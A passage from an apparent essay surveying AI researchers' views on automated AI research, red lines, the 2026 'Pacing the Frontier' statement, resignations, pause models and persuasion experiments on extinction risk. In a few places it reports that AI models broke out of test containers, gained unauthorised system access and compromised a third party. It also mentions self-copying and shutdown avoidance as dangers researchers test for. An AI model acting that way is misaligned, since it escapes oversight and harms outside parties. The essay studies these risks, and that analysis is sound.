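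Enforcement was another problem. A company researcher called verification "a nightmare", and some thought enforcement would take authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. On timing, a former company researcher said a limit could come too early and block useful work, or too late to be useful. Another saw the appeal of a crude rule, calling red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

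A researcher could raise any of these objections without denying the risk. A survey whose only question was "Do you support red lines on AI self-improvement?" would therefore count some very worried people as opponents of safety.

Many of the people who disliked red lines preferred transparency, such as compulsory reports on how far a company has automated its research. Accounts differ on how widely participants shared this view. The abstract says almost all of them favoured transparency, and Field's essay says they "universally agreed" on two priorities, visibility into AI development and the government's capacity to forecast it and respond. The paper itself counts five who clearly preferred transparency to rigid thresholds, often without being asked. These accounts could all be true if most people liked transparency when it came up but only five ranked it above rigid thresholds. Even then,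 "universally agreed" is a strong claim to base on answers to open questions.

Transparency matters more if companies stop releasing their best systems. Of the 20 people who gave a clear answer, 10 expected companies to keep research-capable AI for internal use, 4 expected public release and 6 expected something in between, such as selling a weaker version. The abstract reports that 17 of 25 expected more internal use, perhaps because it includes the mixed answers.

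Those who expected secrecy argued that a release would help competitors (12 transcripts) and use up scarce computing power (10). One former company researcher estimated that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million in researchers' salaries, in which case selling access would be a poor use of the chips. The main argument for release was money (10 transcripts). A startup founder said the labs "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and must show investors growing revenue.

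In line with the case for transparency, Field wants Congress to question AI companies under oath, a government body to measure how long a task AI can complete and to interview company researchers anonymously, and more funding for ways to verify a treaty. He writes that the interviews made the case for concern "harder to dismiss". He also argues that if runaway improvement never comes, very little will have been lost by preparing. That is fair for hearings and measurements, but not for a limit that stops useful research, which was the interviewees' complaint about red lines.

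### What 25 chosen people can show

Field and his colleagues looked for people who had worked on automated AI research or thought hard about it, and found several of them through a safety programme. Most of those they invited did not take part. The 20 of 25 who feared automated research therefore can't be used to estimate how common that fear is among AI researchers. One PhD student in the sample doubted that most AI researchers even think about the problem.

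Small samples are much better for finding out which arguments people use. If one in ten researchers held some view, there would be only about a 7% chance (0.9²⁵) that none of 25 randomly chosen researchers held it. Field didn't choose his participants at random, but he deliberately looked for dissenters, so he probably heard most of the common objections. Participant 25 alone is enough to show that a researcher can take automated AI research very seriously and still not want hard red lines.

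### Since the interviews

Much of the first stage that the interviewees described has already happened. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code by May 2026. Bodkin and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all put the share of their new code written by AI at 75% or more. By August, Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's research and development work, meaning it did most of a task from a general request while a person supervised and approved the result. The claim that AI will soon help build AI, which was a forecast in 2025, is now partly a description of researchers' everyday work.

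The speed-up is harder to measure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a November report on Anthropic by the evaluator METR, which estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate (range 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Salvaggio points out that Anthropic commissioned the report, removed the most useful evidence from the public version and was about to sell shares. This is the interviewees' hype explanation again, though the estimate could be right even if Anthropic had a motive to exaggerate.

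AI remains weaker at coming up with new ideas. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether AI agents could discover a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The UK government's AI Security Institute likewise notes in its *Technical primer* (November 2026) that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

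The fear of secrecy also looks better founded now. Field writes that in July 2026 a model OpenAI was using only internally broke out of its container and compromised a third party. By the time he published his essay, more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies had signed a statement asking for the means to slow automated AI research.

A rule requiring human approval has become easier to satisfy without achieving much. Bodkin and colleagues quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They argue that approving AI's work without understanding it is meaningless. They propose that independent auditors question the people responsible, without AI to help them, and halt the work if those people can't explain it. Someone who objected to red lines in 2025 because nobody could define self-improvement might find this test more practical, since auditors would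 only have to judge whether people understand what they are building.

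## What researchers at the leading companies said and did in 2026

In Field's 2025 interviews, company researchers described their worries anonymously, under participant numbers. In 2026, more than a thousand employees of such companies signed a public statement of concern, and at least one researcher left the industry. Their statements and actions bear on the last two steps, from believing that AI is dangerous to wanting restraint, and from wanting restraint to acting on it.

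At the 2026 World Economic Forum, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind favoured slower development but doubted that an international agreement was feasible, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). By early June, Anthropic wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", Transformer reported in *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

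### What the July statement requests

Employees of several frontier companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) in July. It says the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The signatories say nobody can easily predict how much this would speed up progress, but they see "a real risk" that AI will advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. Society may therefore need "the option to buy time". Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and the tools for slowing down together don't yet exist.

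In the statement, the signatories ask only that the US government back international work on the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They ask for the ability to slow down but do not call for a slowdown. The statement sets no date, limit on computing power or threshold for a pause. Fortune (2026) called the language "notably careful and slightly vague" and suggested that the signatories may have had the regulatory climate in mind.

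A researcher needs much less conviction to sign this than to support a pause. Suppose she thinks there is a 5% chance that the world will urgently need to slow AI down within a few years, and she expects the tools for doing so to take that long to build. She has good reason to want the work to start now, even though she thinks the tools probably won't be needed. She could also sign while opposing any slowdown today.

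Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported 1,134 signatories on 28 July. The number soon rose to 1,171 and had reached 1,386 by September. A copy of the first day's list, which akrolsmir (2026) posted as *Pacing the Frontier*, gives the main employers:

| Employer | Signatories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
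| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| Others | 18 | 2% |

These counts don't show what share of each company's researchers agreed, because nobody counted the people who read the statement and decided not to sign. Almost half of the names came from Anthropic, although Google is a far larger company. Anthropic's staff may be more worried, or they may have found signing easier because their chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed too. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI also signed. Signing shows little defiance when a company's leaders have signed, but 267 people on the first day's list still preferred to stay anonymous.

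### Why they signed

Signatories with different beliefs made the same request. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and wanted everyone to coordinate to slow it down. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, was more interested in making it *common knowledge* that the world might need ways to coordinate, meaning that people would know this and know that others knew it too. He thought the statement would help, and he wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government.

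Laura Weidinger of Google wrote that if AI will be as transformational as electricity, people had "better be intentional" about how they introduce it. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same comparison to argue that AI is a normal technology. Weidinger's comment shows that someone can find the comparison useful and still object to a race, without mentioning extinction. Christian Ryan of Anthropic had another reason. He considered a US-supported effort vital to the liberties of the free world.

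Some signatories wrote that the speed of AI progress had surprised them. Matthew Rahtz, who had spent three years evaluating AI capabilities, called the recent pace "a shock" and wanted "much, much better coordination" to avoid catastrophic harms. Stephanie Chan, also at Google, said progress had surprised her every few months, no matter how often she updated her predictions. She worried that AI might advance far faster than societies can adapt.

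For Rahtz and Chan, surprise at AI's progress and support for coordination seem to go together. This looks like Converse's dynamic constraint, which the AI Impacts averages did not show between 2022 and 2023. But the comments come from people who chose to sign and then to explain themselves. A researcher who was surprised by the same progress but not worried by it would have had no reason to sign.

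### One researcher leaves and another stays

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and worked on *pretraining*, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). He predicted superhuman systems that could "hack anything" and acquire real power, and accused both companies of racing to build them.

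Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). In his view, researchers see the hazards clearly but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He also thought that private companies should not be making this decision alone. *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026) reports a further criticism, that Anthropic was racing to get there first because it believed it was the only responsible company.

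Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. He did not resign. Fortune reported that two current Anthropic employees had responded to Coxon's post in agreement, and Hubinger may be one of them.

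Coxon and Hubinger seem to agree about the danger and about how far safety work has to go, but they had very different jobs. Pretraining makes models more capable, while alignment research is meant to make them do what people intend. The same belief could therefore lead a pretraining researcher to leave because he thinks his work is increasing the risk, and an alignment researcher to stay because he hopes his work will reduce it.

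Others soon gave similar warnings. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Later that month the safety nonprofit Palisade Research released video testimonials (Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*). In one, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said there was at least a 10% chance that AI could lead to human extinction and called this "ridiculously high". In another, Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, an alignment engineer at OpenAI, said the companies were racing "kind of blindfolded".

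A 10% estimate is not unusual among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed, but Hubinger's is more alarming than most of theirs because it covers only ten years. When AI Impacts asked about the next 100 years, the median estimate was 5%.

Sceptics suspect that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products seem all-powerful. That suspicion is reasonable about an advertisement, but it fits Coxon badly, since he gave up his career in the industry and denied that his warning was a "marketing stunt". It also doesn't fit Hubinger very well, because "we have no plan" is a strange thing to advertise. But researchers who stay in the industry have given up less than Coxon, so their conduct is weaker evidence that they mean what they say.

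### How many of their colleagues agree

Hubinger, Nanda and the others chose to speak, and Palisade was collecting warnings, so we can't tell from the number of warnings how common such views are. In November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that anyone could safely release the companies' strongest internal models. "Many" could mean fifty people or several hundred. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop. The employees were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, which would address misuse by customers but not the dangers of automated research inside the company. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

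In *The AI expectations gap*, published in October, Anthropic reported that 91% of the staff who responded to its survey expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Only 39% of US adults agreed, although the two groups had similar views of what AI could already do. Someone could expect such a discovery without expecting a catastrophe, or even an industrial revolution, so these figures can't show whether the employees who expect the most from AI are also the most afraid of it. A confidential survey could find out by asking each employee for a forecast, a risk estimate and a preferred pace of development, and checking which answers go together.

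Among researchers more broadly, Sandle reported in November that more than half of those in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. He saw this as a sign that unease had spread beyond "a small group of safety campaigners". In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic, but that question concerned AI progress in general, so the two figures don't show that support for slowing down has surged. Someone who works on medical imaging, for example, can want the most advanced models to slow down without wanting slower progress in her own subject.

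Treating "more than half" as the view of the field would also require knowing who answered, how the question was worded and who paid for the survey. The total is hard to interpret because it adds "slowing" and "stopping" together, so it could include both people who want a few more months of testing and people who want a ban. It also doesn't show whether the researchers who want restraint are the ones who expect transformative AI.

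### Whether staying is inconsistent

If an engineer said that a bridge had a 10% chance of collapsing and kept building it, most people would conclude that she didn't believe her estimate or didn't care about the people who would use the bridge. An AI researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% and keeps working on AI seems to be in the same position, with far more lives at stake. A 10% chance of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths, so an employee who caused a millionth of that risk would be responsible for 800 expected deaths.

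These beliefs and actions conflict only if the researcher also accepts a principle about how to act, such as that nobody should help with a project that has a 10% chance of killing everyone. A researcher who accepts this principle and continues the work anyway is acting against her own values, even if her work makes no difference to the outcome.

Many researchers would instead ask what difference their work makes. Let p be the chance of catastrophe if a researcher stays and q the chance if she leaves. The expected number of lives she saves by staying is

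(q − p) × 8 billion.

Suppose p is 10% and q is 10.001%. By staying, she saves 80,000 lives in expectation. If the two numbers are swapped, staying causes 80,000 deaths in expectation. A difference of a thousandth of a percentage point could therefore decide whether staying is one of the best or worst things a person ever does, but it is far too small to measure. Hubinger's public estimate is roughly a value for p, which doesn't help anyone work out whether q is higher or lower.

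This calculation doesn't answer Coxon's complaint that private companies are deciding for everyone. Even if staying makes a catastrophe slightly less likely, the people who bear the risk have not agreed to it. A researcher who stays to reduce the risk can, without contradiction, admit this and campaign for public control, as many signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* seem to be doing.

She might also think the benefits justify the danger. In Jones's first example, where AI brings 10% growth a year, society should run it only if the yearly extinction risk is below about 1.7% (10% divided by 6, the value of a year of life in years of consumption). Over ten years this comes to

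1 − e^(−0.1667) ≈ 15%.

Hubinger's "more than 10%" could be above or below that threshold. Jones's answer also depends on treating extinction as no worse than the same number of separate deaths. Nanda evidently doesn't consider a 10% risk acceptable.

### If others would build it anyway

Researchers often justify staying by saying that a competitor would build the same thing. For a single employee, this argument partly depends on how well the company could replace them. If a replacement would do 95% of what Coxon did, his departure removes only 5% of his contribution to Anthropic's progress. The argument is much less convincing for a rare specialist, or if many employees leave together.

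For a company, the reply requires more than a rival that won't stop. Suppose the rival's system has a 10% chance of killing everyone. If a second company builds a system with the same risk and the two fail independently, the total risk is

1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%.

Joining the race then adds 9 percentage points to the risk. It would add nothing if both systems would fail in exactly the same circumstances, and it could reduce the risk if the second company's work made the rival safer. It could also raise the risk further by frightening the rival into taking less care.

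In Conitzer's model, "they will do it anyway" is never a reason to start recursive self-improvement. A developer that starts gains 1 and suffers additional damage r, whatever the other developer does, so it should start only if its gain exceeds that damage. A company that wants to use this argument must explain why its situation differs from the model. For example, its system might prevent a worse one.

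According to Coxon, Anthropic's supposed explanation for racing is that it is the only responsible company. This could be true, but if its rivals believe the same about themselves, at most one company is right. Each would have a coherent reason to race, and together they would create the race that each uses as an excuse. People with valuable shares in these companies also have a motive to believe this explanation.

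One test is whether a company's progress slows after senior researchers leave. Another is whether rivals hurry to overtake a company that delays a model or take the chance to delay as well. Knowing what researchers in China want would also help. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* proposes surveying experts there and in the United States about the risks and the most promising remedies. It predicts mostly contradictory answers at first but says there may be unexpected agreement across borders.

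Leaving can also draw public attention, as well as deprive a company of labour. Coxon's announcement drew far more attention than most research papers. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and said he would soon introduce legislation to pause AI development. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* notes that several AI chief executives called for a slowdown after the resignation. It is unclear how much of this Coxon caused, since Amodei had signed the July statement well before the resignation. But if a public resignation helps governments to act, q might be lower than p even for a researcher whom the company could easily replace.

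### Access to the strongest models

A safety researcher has a better reason to stay, because some dangers may appear only in the most capable models. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Fortune reports that both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and other safeguards. Somebody has to do that work, and people inside the companies have the most direct access to the models and their records.

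Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan doesn't refute this reason, because even a small chance of finding one would be worth a lot. If his team lowered the risk from 10% to 9.99%, it would save 800,000 lives in expectation. But this argument depends on the company using what its safety researchers find, and some insiders have doubts. In the Palisade videos, employees said the companies celebrated people who built new models more than people who urged caution. Rosie Campbell, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, told Reuters that shaping the technology's direction was becoming harder before she left in 2024.

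Safety work could also help the company build dangerous systems faster. Better control over a model makes it more useful, and a respected safety team may reassure customers and regulators who would otherwise demand more of the company. A researcher who cites access as her reason for staying should be able to say what would make her leave, such as the company overruling her team about a serious danger. If nothing would make her leave, access may not be her real reason for staying.

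Outside researchers could test how necessary this access is by developing safety methods on weaker, public models. If those methods usually worked on the strongest models too, a researcher could do much of the same good from a university. If they usually failed, researchers would have a stronger case for staying at the companies, or governments would have a stronger case for making companies give outsiders access. The companies could also publish how often safety staff had objected to a release or a training run, and what happened next. Without such a record, it is very hard to tell whether staff who hope to influence these decisions actually do.

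None of this helps a pretraining researcher much, because his daily work makes the models more powerful even if he plans to move into safety work, donates his salary to it or argues for caution in meetings.

### Restraint by a single company

The companies often say that slowing down alone would achieve little. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who think they can't safely slow the race on their own and want governments, rivals or other institutions to impose restraint on everyone. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes". His view is coherent if a company that slowed down alone would only lose its place in the race.

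Geoffrey Irving, who worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind and is now chief scientist at the nonprofit Resolution, disagrees. He told Reuters, "If you're doing a very dangerous thing, you should just slow down." He thinks the companies exaggerate how much this is purely a coordination problem, and that their version of pacing the frontier amounts to "don't speed up a lot".

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) provides some support for him. It models a race between a leader and a follower, and estimates the chance of a global catastrophe under different policies. The two columns make different assumptions about how long AI's takeoff would last at full speed:

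| Policy | 18-month takeoff | 36-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 87% |
| Leader alone pauses and works on safety | 29% | 49% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 6.7% | 26.1% |
| Both pause for 36 months | 2.3% | 10.3% |

The percentages depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts comparable to Hubinger's. The comparison between policies is more useful. With an 18-month takeoff, the leader's pause cuts the risk by 51 percentage points, about 70% of the reduction from a joint 24-month pause. With a 36-month takeoff, it achieves about 62% of the joint pause's reduction. A joint pause is therefore much better, but pausing alone still cuts the risk substantially.

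But the leader has to choose the best moment, and the follower overtakes it after about 12 months. A company with a lead of only a few weeks has much less time available. Anthropic and OpenAI both launched new models in September 2026, so neither could safely assume it was a year ahead of the other. Good estimates of how far apart the companies are, and of how much safety work a short pause makes possible, would help settle this disagreement more than further estimates of extinction risk.

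An agreement would avoid the problem, but it may be very hard to get. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks it could be harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear arms treaties. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* also says a slowdown may be unlikely because of the industry's competing incentives, and TechRadar reports that China has called the American proposals a "Cold War tactic". These obstacles explain why a worried company might keep going. They are also a reason to take more seriously whatever it can achieve alone, since there may never be an agreement.

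By the end of the year, the companies had also taken some limited action. OpenAI said in September that it had held back a more powerful model than the one it released. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It had also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities.

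The delay to pretraining is closer to what Coxon wanted than a delayed release, which leaves a finished model inside the company. It's also a modest case of a company acting on a belief in danger without waiting for its rivals. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. But Anthropic had other aims too, and the delay could still be worthwhile if staff used the six weeks to fix a serious weakness, or if it persuaded OpenAI or Google to delay a training run of their own.

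## Tests of whether argument changes risk estimates

Coxon's warning reached a huge audience, but nobody knows how many people changed their estimate of the risk because of it. Finding out would require asking people for an estimate before and after they see an argument. A few research groups have run similar tests, mostly with people who aren't AI researchers.

### Four months of paid persuasion

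The Forecasting Research Institute ran the largest test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record on short-range questions, mostly about politics and economics. The rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and similar subjects. Participants revised their forecasts and wrote down their reasons over four stages, working partly in teams.

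The institute paid for accuracy and persuasive reasoning, but it couldn't wait until 2100 to check long-range forecasts. For those questions it used *reciprocal scoring*, in which participants also predict what the other experts and superforecasters will answer, and earn more the closer they come. This gives people a reason to listen to the other side, but it rewards them for knowing what others think rather than for being right.

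Rose Hadshar and the institute give these median forecasts for AI, from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts:

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI reduces the population below 5,000 | 0.38% | 3% |

Participants made these forecasts after months of discussion. Few of them changed their minds, even among the most active, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

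Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence like ideal reasoners, but is less so if people look for evidence that supports what they already think, especially when nobody will check their forecasts for decades. They note in support that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were, and made extreme forecasts only about the distant future. The overestimates fit this explanation well. The timing of the extreme forecasts is weaker evidence, because someone who expects superhuman AI in 2050 has no particular reason to make an extreme forecast about 2024.

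The tournament's format may also have made persuasion harder. In comments on the institute's announcement, one participant said they had waited more than a week for feedback, had forgotten the details by then, and never felt any connection with a team of "mostly anonymous usernames". Another had kept wanting to set up calls and doubted that comment threads were adequate. A different commenter reported that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The tournament is therefore good evidence that months of written argument between near-strangers do little to change risk estimates, but a conversation might do more.

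Some of the short-range forecasts have since resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters had given probabilities of only 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the scores that language models went on to achieve on three benchmarks, while the experts had given 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. But across all 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

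### Assuming that powerful AI arrives

If the two groups disagreed about risk only because they disagreed about when powerful AI would arrive, they should agree once both assume it has arrived. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume the arrival of AGI, which it defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that transforms the world about as much. It also asked about AI that makes the world economy at least 15% larger in one year than in any earlier year.

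| Chance of extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| With no assumption | 0.225% | 2% |
| If AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| If AI brings 15% growth by 2070 | 1% | 3% |

(The top row differs from the earlier table because it covers only people who answered the later survey.)

Both the experts and the superforecasters thought powerful AI would make extinction several times more likely, so their beliefs about impact and risk were connected. With no assumption about AGI, the experts' estimate of extinction risk was about 9 times the superforecasters'. It was still 6 times as high when both groups assumed AGI, so most of the disagreement was about what AGI would do.

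The experts' median risk estimate tripled when they assumed AGI, but rose only from 2% to 3% when they assumed explosive growth. Only about 23 experts answered, so the difference may be noise, but it makes sense. Someone can expect AI to make the world much richer without expecting it to replace people in every job, and replacing people in every job is closer to the first premise of Russell's argument.

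A superforecaster who gave both median answers would have to put the chance of AGI by 2070 at no more than 0.225 / 1 = 22.5% for her answers to be coherent. A higher chance would imply more overall risk than she reported. This check is rough because the medians may come from different people and the later question covered extinction from any cause, which allows a slightly higher chance of AGI.

The institute also asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to prevent various catastrophes. Both groups gave AI the largest share, despite their tenfold disagreement about risk. Persuading the superforecasters to accept the experts' risk estimate might therefore not have changed how they would spend extra money.

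METR used a different method to study how beliefs about AI's impact affect beliefs about its dangers. In a 2025 pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, it asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters about a scenario in which AI progress becomes three times as fast, so that a two-year period before 2029 brings as much progress as the six years from 2018 through 2023. The experts all had experience in technical AI research or AI forecasting, but METR says they don't represent AI experts in general.

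The experts gave this acceleration in progress a median chance of 20%, and the superforecasters gave it 8%. METR then asked everyone to suppose that AI had beaten human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. Under that assumption, the medians were 20.5% and 18%, so the gap between the two groups shrank from 12 percentage points to 2.5.

The results were different for the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving within a year and a rise in disasters on the scale of COVID-19. Without assuming any acceleration, the experts gave a median estimate above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters gave one below 0.5%. When participants assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions, so the ratio between their estimates stayed about the same. For example, if an expert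 at 18% and a superforecaster at 0.5% both double their estimates, they end at 36% and 1%, and the gap between them grows from 17.5 to 35 percentage points.

The experts generally assumed that such an acceleration would mean AGI. The superforecasters were split on this, and they expected physical barriers and human intervention to prevent the worst outcomes. Only part of the exercise was about risk, because a change in energy use is an impact rather than a harm.

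### Eight weeks between the worried and the sceptical

People might change their risk estimates more if they had more time and better opponents. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project from April and May 2023 that brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 who were not. Over eight weeks they read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

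| Median chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The gap shrank by about a fifth, almost entirely because the worried group became less worried. The arguments may not have caused this, since many participants did not attribute their changes to anything they had heard during the project.

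Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. Rosenberg and colleagues report that each group could summarise the other's arguments well. A reader of their post objected that the worried group's own summary began with the idea that survival requires many things to go right, which the sceptics' version left out. The omission matters because it affects which side has the burden of proof. But 80 hours is far longer than most AI researchers will ever spend on the subject.

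The sceptics did expect powerful AI. They gave a median chance of 90% to AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%. A sceptic with both median answers would put the chance of catastrophe, given powerful AI, at no more than

0.12 / 0.90 ≈ 0.13%.

A researcher can expect powerful AI and have reasons for thinking that catastrophe won't follow. Her position is very confident, but it isn't a contradiction. It would achieve nothing to point out to her that she expects powerful AI, because she already knows that.

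Those reasons were partly about timing. The median sceptic thought AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median worried participant said 2045. The groups gave similar chances, 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried participants, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. They also disagreed about what would happen if AI became powerful, including how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

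The participants looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers by 2030 would do most to change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown, but Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups' estimates. The worried group's most important cruxes were about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power.

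The sceptics generally did not find theoretical arguments for AI risk persuasive and distrusted chains of reasoning with many steps, so Russell's five premises would probably not win them over. But they said they would respond to real demonstrations. OpenAI and Anthropic have since reported models breaking out of test environments, so a simple follow-up would be to ask the same 22 people for new estimates.

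Another highly informative crux for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds. Being influenced by peers can be reasonable, since a well-informed colleague's opinion is evidence. It can also lead a person who hears a good argument to wait and see what colleagues think of it, as Converse's view of belief systems would suggest.

Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, and the worried participants came through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. Both groups had settled and unusually strong views. The typical AI researcher, who has never thought about the question for more than an hour, might be much easier to persuade.

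### An evening lecture

Some evidence suggests that newcomers do change their risk estimates after hearing arguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he co-wrote. Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

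About 180 people came, and 89 answered both surveys. They chose one of seven ranges to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The average, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 kept them the same.

| How much they had heard about the arguments before | People | Went up | Went down | Average change, in points |
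|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Kestin and Soares call the fall among experts noteworthy but tentative. The fall amounts to two people, and the "experts" were people who claimed to know the arguments very well, whether or not they worked on AI.

Before the talk, how much people had heard of the arguments had no significant relationship with how worried they were. This counts against reading the table as showing that people raise their estimates when they first hear the arguments and have little left to learn later, because those who already knew the arguments should then have arrived with higher estimates. Perhaps the effect of a first encounter wears off, or perhaps some of the people who read further find good replies. A second survey a few months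 later would help distinguish these explanations, but Kestin and Soares report only the one taken on the night.

They also had no control group. People who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may give the answer he hopes for, even anonymously. The audience also differed from AI researchers. It had come to hear why everyone will die and already put the chance at 50%, compared with the researchers' median of 5%.

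### Which readings researchers liked

Gates, who conducted the 97 interviews, also worked with Collin Burns on a pilot study of written material. In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* they report showing eight readings and talks to about 28 researchers, randomly selected from authors at three leading machine learning conferences. The researchers rated each one from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. The overall order was:

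1. Jacob Steinhardt's "More Is Different for AI"
2. Gates's talk about the interviews
3. Sam Bowman's case for language researchers to engage with safety
4. John Schulman's answers to frequent arguments about alignment
5. Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine"
6. Paul Christiano's overview of alignment research
7. Ajeya Cotra's explanation of why alignment could be hard
8. Joe Carlsmith's talk on existential risk from power-seeking AI

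Researchers preferred technical pieces by other machine learning researchers. They disliked philosophical approaches and a focus on existential risk. Much like the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration, they asked for empirical evidence. Carlsmith's talk ranked last, though it is probably the most careful statement of the whole argument in the set.

But Gates and Burns didn't ask for risk estimates or whether a text had changed anyone's mind, so their ratings show only which texts researchers liked. Commenters on the study pointed out that Steinhardt's series barely mentions alignment and makes no explicit claim about existential risk, so it may have been rated highest because it says little that anyone would dispute. One commenter guessed that a typical researcher would read it and carry on unaffected, while someone who watched Gates's talk would at least learn that alignment is a real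 field.

The order of the top few pieces also means little. The average liking score was 5.7 for Steinhardt and 5.4 for Gates, and with so few readers that difference could easily be due to chance. Everyone read the pieces in the same order, starting with Russell and Bowman, and saw the authors' names. Someone could test how much reputation matters by giving half the readers Cotra's essay under the name of a famous machine learning researcher.

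### None of these tests isolated a consistency argument

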